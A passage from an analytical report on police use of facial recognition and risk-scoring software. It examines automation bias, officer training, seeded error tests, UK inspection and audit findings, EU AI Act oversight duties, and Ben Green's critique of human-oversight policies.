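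The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports no fall in Sit-D officers' overall activity, which includes traffic stops, warrants and recovered guns, so less police work does not explain the effects on force and arrests. It also says that these effects appeared to shrink over the following year, though the later results were not statistically different from the earlier ones.

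Asking what else could explain a scene is close to what an investigator needs to do with a face match. In the Jacksonville case, an officer with this habit might have asked whether the man in the photographs was the person who had sent them. An officer who has practised recalling evidence against her view might also notice that the suspect was at work that day.

But no software advised the Chicago officers, so the trial cannot show that Sit-D would make anyone less likely to follow a wrong match. It taught officers to question their own first impressions, and they may not think of a computer's answer as one. It also would not help an operator who carefully compares two different men and still believes they are the same person. Fewer arrests and less force do not necessarily mean more correct decisions, which the researchers could measure only in the simulator and other tests.

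The course was also much longer than a short warning about automation bias, and it cost between $807 and $864 an officer. Giving sixteen hours of training to each of the roughly 6,000 people who can search the Police National Database would take 96,000 hours, not counting any training for investigators. The Chicago force saved more than it spent because trained officers took about half as many days off for injuries, but a course on checking face matches would not produce that saving.

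### Accountability and judging first

Training competes for time and money with changes to the job itself, such as making people answer for their mistakes. In the flight simulations by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

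The result may depend on what people are held accountable for. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a paper about hiring software, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. If police supervisors ask a face-search operator only how many leads he produced this month, he is accountable for finding matches, and every doubtful face he passes on improves his figures. He would have more reason to be careful if they also asked how many of those leads pointed to the wrong person.

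Supervisors can't rely on officers' memories of what they checked. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who says after a wrongful arrest that she compared the ears may sincerely believe it, so the force needs her notes from the time.

Another change is to hide the advice until the person has made a judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some saw it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. They also liked these designs less, and people who enjoy hard thinking gained the most.

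The West Point experiment used the same order for everyone. This may partly explain why even the public followed fewer than one in five pieces of wrong advice, while the radiologists did so badly. The tasks were too different to be sure, and the radiologists' task was much harder.

A screen that hides a risk score until the custody officer has entered his own estimate works on every shift, even if he has forgotten the training course and doesn't remember that he is biased. But it can't make his estimate accurate, and officers in a hurry may type in anything to reveal the score. A force would have to compare officers' estimates with what later happened to find out whether they were still making serious estimates.

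Having officers make their own judgement before they see the system's output is also of little use with live facial recognition on the street, because an officer has no reason to look at a particular passer-by until the system issues an alert. In this setting, a force depends more on training and on officers who are good at recognising faces.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Questionnaires after a course can't show whether it worked. Most of the Australian officials on the half-day face-comparison course thought they had improved, but they had not. To find out, a force needs seeded tests, in which it plants wrong results and watches what officers do with them.

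For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it press a button and learn that it was a test, and those who miss it are told that they did. This gives the airport a score for each screener and gives screeners regular practice with dangers they may never meet in a real bag.

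Some forensic laboratories go further and disguise the whole test case. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, staff prepare mock evidence, package it like any other and send it in among the real cases. An analyst who doesn't know which case is the test can't take special care over it. Dror and Wertheim tested their fingerprint examiners in the same way.

Retrospective face searches would suit this method well. A force could photograph volunteers who have never been in custody, make the pictures look like CCTV stills and submit them as ordinary requests. The software would return 50 lookalikes, and the operator should reject them all. The force would also have to add other volunteers' pictures to the database, so that the operator had some correct matches to find. Someone would have to intercept the results before they reached an investigator, because the lookalikes are real people whom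 the police could arrest.

Live facial recognition is harder to test. A volunteer could walk past the cameras while the system shows the officer a false alert for him, but this would tie up a team on a busy street. Recorded footage would avoid that but is less realistic. With risk scores, a force can't plant a case whose outcome is already known, but it could remove a conviction from the data used to calculate a score, leave it in the file the officer reads, and see whether the officer notices that the score is too low. The Allegheny call workers faced much the same test by accident.

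Planting too many errors in a test makes officers score better than they perform in normal work. If one live alert in 200 is false and the force raises this to one in five by planting errors, officers will start to look for false alerts. This matters less for candidate lists, because operators already expect to reject most of the candidates.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose an officer reviews 10 planted false matches and rejects 8. Her score is 80 per cent, but luck may have raised or lowered it. Someone who rejects only 44 per cent of false matches in the long run would still reject 8 or more out of 10 about one time in 40, and someone who rejects slightly more than 97 per cent would reject 8 or fewer about as rarely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate therefore runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so she may miss more than half of all false matches or hardly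 any.

A longer test narrows the range slowly.

| Planted false matches | Rejected | True rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

A force should not rank officers by a test with 10 planted errors. If two officers would each catch 65 per cent of such errors in the long run, their scores would still differ by three or more about one time in four, and a manager might send the lower scorer for training she needed no more than her colleague did. But an officer who accepts all 10 false matches very probably has a long-run rate below 31 per cent, and she should stop reviewing matches until she has had help.

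Most officers will not review 100 planted errors in a year, especially if the force keeps them rare. If one result in 200 contains a planted error, an officer would have to review 20,000 results to encounter 100. For operators who search every day, a force can combine their scores on planted errors over several years, provided that neither the software nor the operator's skill has changed much over that time.

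The same short test works much better for judging a course. Suppose a force has 200 officers to train but can only take 100 at a time. It chooses the first 100 by lot and trains them, then gives all 200 a test with 10 planted false matches before training the rest. Each group makes 1,000 decisions on false matches. Even if officers' true rejection rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points, each group's average will be accurate to within about 4 points. If the trained group rejects 80 per cent of the false matches and the other group rejects 70 per cent, the course has almost certainly helped. A difference of 2 points would be too small to show whether it had.

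The test should include correct matches, because officers who have merely become suspicious of everything will reject those too. The force also has to repeat the test after six months or a year, before training the second group if that training can wait that long. Otherwise it will learn only how people behave just after a warning, which is what Skitka learned about her students.

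## What police are taught and what inspectors have found

In its March 2022 report, *Technology rules?*, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for compulsory training for officers and officials who use algorithms in the justice system. They would learn how to use each tool, what the law allows, how a tool can be biased and why they should interpret its output cautiously. An officer could study all of this in a classroom without ever seeing the tool make a mistake, and in some of the experiments, seeing mistakes helped most.

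The government rejected most of the committee's recommendations, replying that existing laws and oversight bodies already kept police technology in check. In November 2026 the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a national inspection of one of these tools, retrospective facial recognition. It found that training and guidance existed mostly for operators who run the searches, and that investigators who act on the results didn't always get what they needed.

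### What a face-search operator has to learn

Only trained and licensed users can search faces on the Police National Database. They are trained by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Summary* of its test of the Cognitec software. The Home Office also expects both the user and the investigator to compare the images by eye, which is difficult, but only the user needs a licence.

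Under a procedure like the one in South Wales and Gwent, much of the user's job is following rules and on-screen steps, which a short course can teach.

Comparing the faces is much harder to teach. Even after the three-day course that Towler and colleagues tested, trainees were no better than students at comparing realistic pictures. A licence therefore shows that an operator has learned the system and its rules, but not that he can compare faces well.

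### The investigators who receive the results

Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, asked for the inspection in November 2025, the same month police settled the wrongful arrest claim in South Wales. It led to a 58-page report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces: the British Transport Police, the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. They did not visit Thames Valley Police, whose officers had interviewed Alvi Choudhury two months earlier.

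Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a face search and the need for corroboration. Less experienced ones often understood these less well, and some did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to passages of the report quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

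Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search, so the people who receive the most results are the least likely to understand them. New investigators may request more searches because they probably deal with more shop thefts, where a picture may be the only lead. A detective with ten years in the same town may also recognise the thief without software.

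It is hard to tell how common these mistakes are, because a small number of cases could mean either that officers seldom over-rely on the software or that few files show what an officer did after receiving a match. Inspectors also could not be sure whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch objects that because forces do not record how they use the technology, people could become suspects without any documented reason. It cites Choudhury's arrest and that of a roofer in Harlesden, north-west London, whose case reached court.

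The score attached to a match measures similarity, not probability. Big Brother Watch is alarmed that officers treat a match as evidence rather than as "a probability score", but by calling the score a probability it makes the same mistake as the barristers in the South Wales case. If specialists get this wrong, new constables can't be expected to get it right without being told.

It would be easy to teach every investigator that a match is "intelligence, not evidence", and doing so would correct the misunderstanding that inspectors found. But investigators might still not know what counts as corroboration. One might arrest a man because he also fits the witness's description, thinking she had followed the rule, even though any lookalike would probably fit it too. A better course would give investigators several case files and ask what evidence would remain in each without the match.

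### What 779 database users knew

The Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users alongside the inspection report. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure.

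The survey covered only people who can use the database, and most of the existing training was designed for them. Investigators without access may well know less.

The 779 users were only 13 per cent of those eligible, so the results may not be typical. About 260 of them were wrong or unsure about the legal rule. Among all eligible users, the share could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if everyone who did not take part knew the rule, to 91 per cent, if none of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't narrow the range. People interested in facial recognition may have been more likely to answer, in which case other users probably know less. Users unhappy with their training may also have been keen to say so.

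Even at the lowest figure, about 260 people with access to millions of custody photographs could not correctly say what a match proves. If each of them handled only one search a week, together they would handle more than 13,000 a year.

Someone who can't recall any training may still have had some. One user might have taken a good course in 2019 and nothing since, while another might have clicked through an online lesson in March and forgotten it by June. Both would have given the same answer in the survey, although the first needs a refresher and the second needs a better lesson.

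The finding also casts doubt on one official remedy for the software's unequal error rates. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told the data protection regulator they were addressing these differences partly through additional staff training. If so, the extra training either had not reached most of the users surveyed or had made little impression on them.

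### Audits that most forces did not complete

Each force is supposed to audit 1 per cent of its face-search records. LBC gives the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures on how many did so:

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
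| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The numbers add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales, so each force was apparently counted only once. Twelve forces met or exceeded the requirements, while the other 31 did not meet them or could not show that they had.

Even a force that follows the rule may learn very little from it. Two forces made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Suppose officers acted on a match without corroboration in one case in 50. A force with 900 requests would audit nine files and have about a five in six chance of finding no such case. A force with 25,000 requests would audit 250 files and could expect to find five. A small force needs to audit a much larger share of its records to learn much, perhaps all of those that led to an arrest.

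The auditor also needs to see what happened after the search. If the record ends when the operator sends a name to the investigator, the auditor can check whether the search had a lawful purpose but not whether anyone compared the photographs again or checked an alibi. Better records are possible, since inspectors praised FaceReveal, the software West Yorkshire Police uses to manage and analyse its searches, according to Biometric Update.

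### What has to change by the end of 2027

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, and most of those that affect training and supervision have deadlines in 2027. Biometric Update's account includes these:

| Deadline | Who must act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | College of Policing | Review the training of database users and make guidance on face searches part of national investigator training |
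| Mid-2027 | Every force | Have a policy on face searches |
| 30 June 2027 | Home Office | Consider new legislation and require a statutory code of practice |
| End of 2027 | National Police Chiefs' Council | Decide what information forces must keep about their searches |
| December 2027 | Home Office | Set up a national facial recognition system, with mandatory training in place |

The change to investigator training matters most because it is aimed at the people inspectors were most worried about. Its reach will depend on who takes the national courses. A trainee detective will presumably hear about face searches during her course, but a uniformed officer who investigates shop thefts between emergency calls might never take one. Someone who qualified last year might not take another for a long time.

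The timing is also awkward, because the College has until June to review its training for database users, and the Home Office is due to have a new national system running six months later. What operators have learned about the old system's scores will then no longer apply, although lessons about when a result is evidence still will.

At more than 25,000 search requests a month, police will make over 300,000 between the inspection report and the deadline for mandatory training. Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead for the database, said the council was already helping chief constables strengthen training and oversight. Forces can tell their investigators now that a match isn't evidence, before a new national course is ready.

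### The data protection audits

The ICO, the data protection regulator, also examined some of the same practices. In the year to August 2026 it completed five audits, one of which covered both South Wales and Gwent. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

The worst result was in Greater Manchester, where the regulator gave only "limited" assurance for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what. A force will struggle to train operators and investigators if it hasn't decided what each must do. Greater Manchester made 5,290 retrospective searches in 2023–24, compared with 1,727 by South Wales Police, according to Home Office statistics in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's review.

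The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) found good practice at Essex and Leicestershire police, but also room to strengthen staff training. Essex had paused its live facial recognition before the audit because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias. Biometric Update reports that Essex had earlier recorded only one false match in 383,000 scans. The pause suggests that someone in the force had not relied on that figure alone.

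The last audit covered London's Metropolitan Police. The regulator made 11 recommendations about the force's use of live facial recognition and 18 about its retrospective searches. The three urgent recommendations all concerned retrospective searches. Biometric Update reports that the force was not refreshing its training on the live system and did not officially record who had completed it.

These administrative problems affect policing on the street. A sergeant choosing officers for a deployment can't look up who has had the training. After a wrongful stop, the force may be unable to tell whether the officer never learned how to check an alert or learned and forgot. It also can't compare trained officers with untrained ones, so it can't tell whether its course works.

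Despite these gaps, the regulator rated both of the Met's systems "reasonable", the second-highest of its four grades. The grade describes how well a force's procedures support compliance with data protection law. A force whose officers are poor at comparing faces could still earn it if its policies, impact assessments and records are in order.

Some of the regulator's advice would help reviewers directly. It wants all forces to keep full logs of their facial recognition use, check its accuracy regularly and set standards for image quality. With a written standard, an operator can reject a blurred still without arguing with an investigator who badly wants an identification.

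In Scotland, the 2025 review recommended a training needs analysis for all officers and staff who regularly do this work, according to Computer Weekly. This means finding out what each group does and what it doesn't know before anyone designs a course. In the English inspection, operators and investigators misunderstood different things. A Scottish analysis might find the same, in which case a single course for both groups would waste much of their time.

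### Detroit's arrests and its settlement

The best-known attempt to combine new training with new rules is in Detroit, where police have wrongly arrested at least three people after facial recognition searches. In 2019 they arrested Michael Oliver on suspicion of grabbing someone's phone, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches. The software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's camera to his driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of a photographic line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

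The third was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. Detroit's 2019 rule limiting face searches to serious crimes could not have helped her, because carjacking is a serious crime.

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. The settlement restricts arrests and line-ups that rely on a face match. It also requires Detroit to train its officers in the risks of the technology, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

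Detroit police have since made fewer searches. Officers may have learned to be more doubtful of the results, or they may have seen less point in requesting a match that could no longer get them a warrant. The publicity may also have discouraged them. Because the policy and the training changed together, the fall in searches cannot show what the training achieved.

Fewer searches also do not necessarily mean better checking. The city lost nothing if officers stopped submitting pictures too poor to yield a useful match, but if they stopped submitting good ones, some crimes may have gone unsolved, and the matches they still received may have had no more scrutiny than before.

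The restriction on warrants has a clear advantage over the course because a supervisor or judge can refuse an application that relies on a match and a line-up, even if the officer who wrote it has forgotten everything she was taught.

### Other American police

Police departments outside Detroit have also treated matches as proof. *The Washington Post* identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to an arrest. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

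The figure counts departments rather than cases, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the arrests lacked such evidence. Departments that kept detailed records and shared them may also be more careful than the rest.

Biometric Update argues that the police, not the software, are usually to blame for these arrests. In the eight wrongful arrests known at the time, officers had failed to check alibis or had ignored obvious physical differences, such as Woodruff's pregnancy. The argument has some merit, because detectives learn to check alibis long before they use a face search, and a lesson about algorithms will not help an officer who knows what to do and doesn't do it. But if officers are less likely to check an alibi when a computer has named the suspect, the software still plays a part. Testing this would require comparing these cases with others in which an anonymous caller named the suspect.

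By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The true number of such arrests may be higher, because some people may never have learned that police used a face recognition search.

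In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined seven federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI and the Secret Service. All seven had begun using commercial or non-profit face-search services without requiring any training. They made about 60,000 searches without a training requirement in place, nearly all the searches the auditors could count. By April 2023, only two of the seven had introduced a requirement.

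At the FBI, 196 people had used one of the services, but only 10 had completed the training for it. FBI officials had told others in the bureau that the training was mandatory, when in practice they had only recommended it. A manager who relied on what they said would have wrongly believed that every user was trained.

The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which run the seven agencies, accepted the auditors' recommendations. The Justice Department then adopted an interim policy on facial recognition in December 2023. The FBI's experience suggests that agencies should check how many users have completed a required course before relying on the requirement.

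### Pressure to search more

British police are also under pressure to make more searches. In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to search any suitable image before closing an investigation, and the National Police Chiefs' Council welcomed the advice. UK forces now make roughly 50,000 more searches a year than they did in 2024.

The inspectorate's two messages are compatible, since a force can search more often and also check the results properly. But the inspectorate told forces in 2025 that they should search more, and the deadlines for better training don't fall until 2027. Until then, the results of the extra searches may go to investigators who don't know what to do with them.

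If operators wrongly passed on an innocent person in one search in 200, an extra 50,000 searches a year would bring another 250 innocent people to police attention. The extra searches may also produce a higher share of wrong leads than the existing ones, because police have presumably already searched many of the best pictures. The Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects in 2024–25, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), and about 7,300 remained unidentified.

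Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully opposed the higher threshold of 2024 because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Operators in such a force may learn in training to reject doubtful matches and then hear from colleagues that they are not finding enough people.

Police also use facial recognition for quite minor matters. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* mentions searches over stolen post and anti-social behaviour, and in 16 Essex investigations where police concluded there had been no crime. Cheshire has made face searches part of its crime management system to find suspects for theft and similar offences. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) describes Cheshire's approach for other forces but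 labels it "untested".

Searching an image before closing a case may give the victim of a theft an answer she would otherwise never have had. But an investigator about to close a case has usually run out of other evidence, so if the search returns the wrong name, there may be nothing in the file to contradict it.

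## The duty of human oversight and the objection that people cannot fulfil it

Police can search more without harming more innocent people only if somebody catches the extra mistakes. Lawmakers in Europe and North America usually give that job to the person who reviews the result. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to British police, but it describes in the most detail what a reviewer must be able to do.

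### What the AI Act asks for

The current text of the Act's Article 14, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many policing tools. The people overseeing them must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

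The company that supplies the system has to make this awareness possible, and might try to do so with an on-screen warning. But Skitka's students did no better when the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the duty is hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer was biased, a regulator would usually need to know which decision was right, and this is often unknown.

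The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it. The Act requires this because an incorrect match can have serious consequences, according to a recital reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing and border control if they consider two checks disproportionate. A country could therefore require two checks from a company that identifies people by camera but only one from the police, even though the police can arrest the people they identify.

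Article 14 also doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer. In the earlier worked example, the reviewers let through almost twice as many false matches when the second knew the first one's answer as when they worked separately.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Police must record each retrospective face search in the case file. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the offence, so many searches of CCTV stills would probably be exempt.

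Article 26 also forbids police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on the output" of a retrospective search. If an operator's agreement with the software satisfied this rule, the rule would not have prevented the wrongful arrest in South Wales. The wording seems to require more, because it concerns the basis for the decision, and an operator who approves a match adds no new evidence about the crime.

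### Weaker and later duties

Article 4 originally obliged organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, which the German regulator describes in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed and responsible way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires only that organisations "take measures to support" its development. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A police force could perhaps comply by offering an online lesson, even if its officers soon forgot it.

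The lawmakers' reasons included the burden on smaller businesses, which is a poor reason to ask less of a police force. The change will matter less for high-risk tools once Article 26 applies, because their overseers will then have to have the necessary competence. For tools outside the high-risk category, Article 4 may be the only training duty in the Act.

The Omnibus also postponed the stronger duties.

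| Duty | When it applies to policing tools |
|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Now, in the weaker wording in force since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk tools (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for high-risk tools in use before that date | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

A force that starts using a face-search system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply to it.

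### British law and the Bridges judgment

In British data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". The extent of profiling is relevant to whether involvement is meaningful, but the Act sets no minimum time or skill for the reviewer. An operator who compares two photographs before approving a match would probably count as meaningfully involved, even if he is bad at comparing faces.

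In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Equality law also required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done so.

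The force argued in its defence that an officer checked every match before anyone intervened. The court said this did not fulfil the equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying others. A British force therefore can't substitute human review for examining the tool. The court did not decide how good the reviewers have to be.

The government cites the case in its *Options assessment* for new legislation on police facial recognition. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office admits that the present rules are a "patchwork". Someone in Croydon who wanted to understand why police may scan faces on the local high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and the force's own documents. The Home Office proposes a new oversight body that could set standards,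 investigate misuse and enforce the rules.

The consultation closed in February 2026, and Biometric Update's *UK lawmakers prepare for contentious national digital ID, police biometrics bills* reports that the government had not published its conclusions by early May. Later that month, the King's Speech placed the framework in a forthcoming Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) proposes putting general rules in the Act and details in secondary legislation. That would suit standards for reviewers, which may have to change whenever the software does.

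Canada's directive on automated decisions, at least in its 2021 version, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 that people who operate high-impact AI need enough training to interpret its output. That instruction does not bind city police such as Detroit's. Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when officials use facial recognition in important decisions. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy rate for the reviewer.

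### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules may do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, guidance papers and documents about disputed risk tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials may depart from a tool's advice, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

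1. These policies let governments use faulty or controversial tools on the ground that a person will correct them.
2. The evidence shows that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make the tools look safe without making them safe, and move the blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who operate it.

Green concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard until they have shown that it works, and that they should not use some tools at all.

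The first premise fits British policy well, since the Home Office defends facial recognition on the grounds that an officer makes the decision. It also fits Allegheny County, where officials claimed that their child-protection score had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers used their own discretion.

This objection fits the AI Act less well. Green was writing about a draft, which he acknowledged required companies to assess their tools in advance. Under Article 14, human oversight is now meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Lawmakers who use reviewers as a second safeguard can accept that reviewers will miss some mistakes, as long as the first safeguard is good. But a police force may have only the second safeguard until 2027 or 2030.

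### How badly people correct tools

Green's most direct evidence about police comes from London, where researchers found that officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Review can still be useful with a record this poor. Suppose 20 of 100 matches were correct and officers accepted 60. If those 60 included all 20 correct matches, the officers rejected 40 of the 80 wrong ones, which would have got through without review.

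Reviewers can also make results worse. Green cites American studies in which judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead, often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He mentions the Allegheny call workers, who caught many of their tool's errors, but regards their success as an exception.

Green also has a general reason to expect oversight to fail. Governments usually buy a tool because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias, but it can't make people better than the tool.

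The objection is persuasive when the person and the tool have the same information. A custody officer who reads only the records that HART used has little chance of finding its errors. But an investigator who is worse than software at comparing faces can still learn from an employer that the suspect was at work when the crime happened. The Allegheny workers could also open the records their tool had misread.

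Green doubts that people can combine a tool's advice with other evidence, because they give more weight to whatever the tool emphasises. The studies he cites are mostly about simulated bail and sentencing decisions, where a risk score made people care more about risk and less about other considerations. A true alibi is different because it rules a man out however much he looks like the burglar, so the danger is that the investigator never asks for it.

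The second premise is therefore true in a weaker form. People catch some of a tool's mistakes, and they probably catch more when they have information the tool lacks. But governments have no good evidence for relying on people to catch nearly all of a tool's mistakes.

Some official guidance would make it harder to tell which reviewers do the job well. According to Green, European and British regulators warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. Officers A and B in the earlier example agreed with their tool equally often, but only A caught any of its mistakes. If officers were judged by how often they agree with the tool, one could look independent just by rejecting a few correct results.

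### The comparison with unaided police work

A tool with an unreliable reviewer may still be better than no tool. Green himself says that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are bad at judging when to depart from it. It would be unfair to reject a tool because its reviewer misses some errors while ignoring the errors officers make without it.

The comparison does not always favour the tool, however. HART was only slightly more accurate than Durham's officers, and the force found it too costly to maintain.

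With face searches, police often have no suspect until the software suggests one. Without it, police investigating the Milton Keynes burglary might have arrested no one, and their inquiries would almost certainly never have led to Alvi Choudhury. When officers miss an error in such a case, an innocent person whom they had no other reason to suspect becomes a suspect. But the same searches also identify thieves and violent men whom police would otherwise not have found.

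A fair comparison would count both kinds of result and set them against the wrongful arrests that follow from mistaken witnesses and malicious tips. The 2026 inspection found that British forces do not collect the data for this, so neither defenders nor critics of facial recognition can yet show whether reviewed searches lead to fewer or more wrongful arrests than ordinary detective work.

### When oversight gives cover

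Green's best example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*. In that 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they exercised discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

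Green sees a contradiction here. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that must not change any. One possible answer for the court is that a score can influence a decision without determining it. But the court upheld this sentence because the score had made no difference, and that can't justify using scores in general. The court also did no more than list the tool's faults, and left judges to correct for them.

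*Bridges* shows that courts need not accept this kind of reassurance. South Wales Police also pointed to a human decision-maker, but the judges still asked what the force had done to examine its software. Human oversight protects a bad tool from scrutiny only if courts, ministers and the public accept the reviewer's presence in place of evidence about the tool.

Green argues separately that governments should not use some tools at all. He thinks police facial recognition would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, and that good reviewers would only make it harder to oppose. Someone who considers the technology acceptable in principle can agree with everything he writes about human error and still reject a ban.

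A workshop in Britain suggests that people treat these questions separately. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 15 members of the police, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 uses of AI. The participants worked in small groups and marked each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable.

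All four groups that returned a verdict on predicting reoffending called it unacceptable, objecting to the idea itself rather than to how a force might carry it out. All three that returned a verdict on live facial recognition rated it medium risk, meaning that police could use it in specific circumstances with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race equality, so the participants did not represent the public or the police as a whole. Still, they distinguished between two tools that could both satisfy a rule requiring a human decision.

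### Who takes the blame

After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, three companies that had supplied parts of the face-search system blamed the people who used it. The police chief said on national television that facial recognition had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green notes that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

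The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such employees a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

The detective in Detroit was partly responsible for what went wrong. Detectives can check where a suspect was, but this investigation relied instead on showing a line-up to someone who had seen only the footage. However, the detective had not chosen the system or decided that detectives could use it with so few restrictions. The chief was right that the investigation was bad, but he was also responsible for the conditions in which it took place.

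Elish's description fits better where the person could not have prevented the harm. A custody officer who follows a risk score cannot know that the software failed to load half the suspect's record if her screen doesn't show it. Blaming her would be unjust and would leave the fault in place for the next officer.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green, who does not want to hand decisions over to machines, proposes that an agency should first justify a tool in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and then obtain approval from the public or an elected body. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required city departments to get this kind of approval from the council before using surveillance technology.

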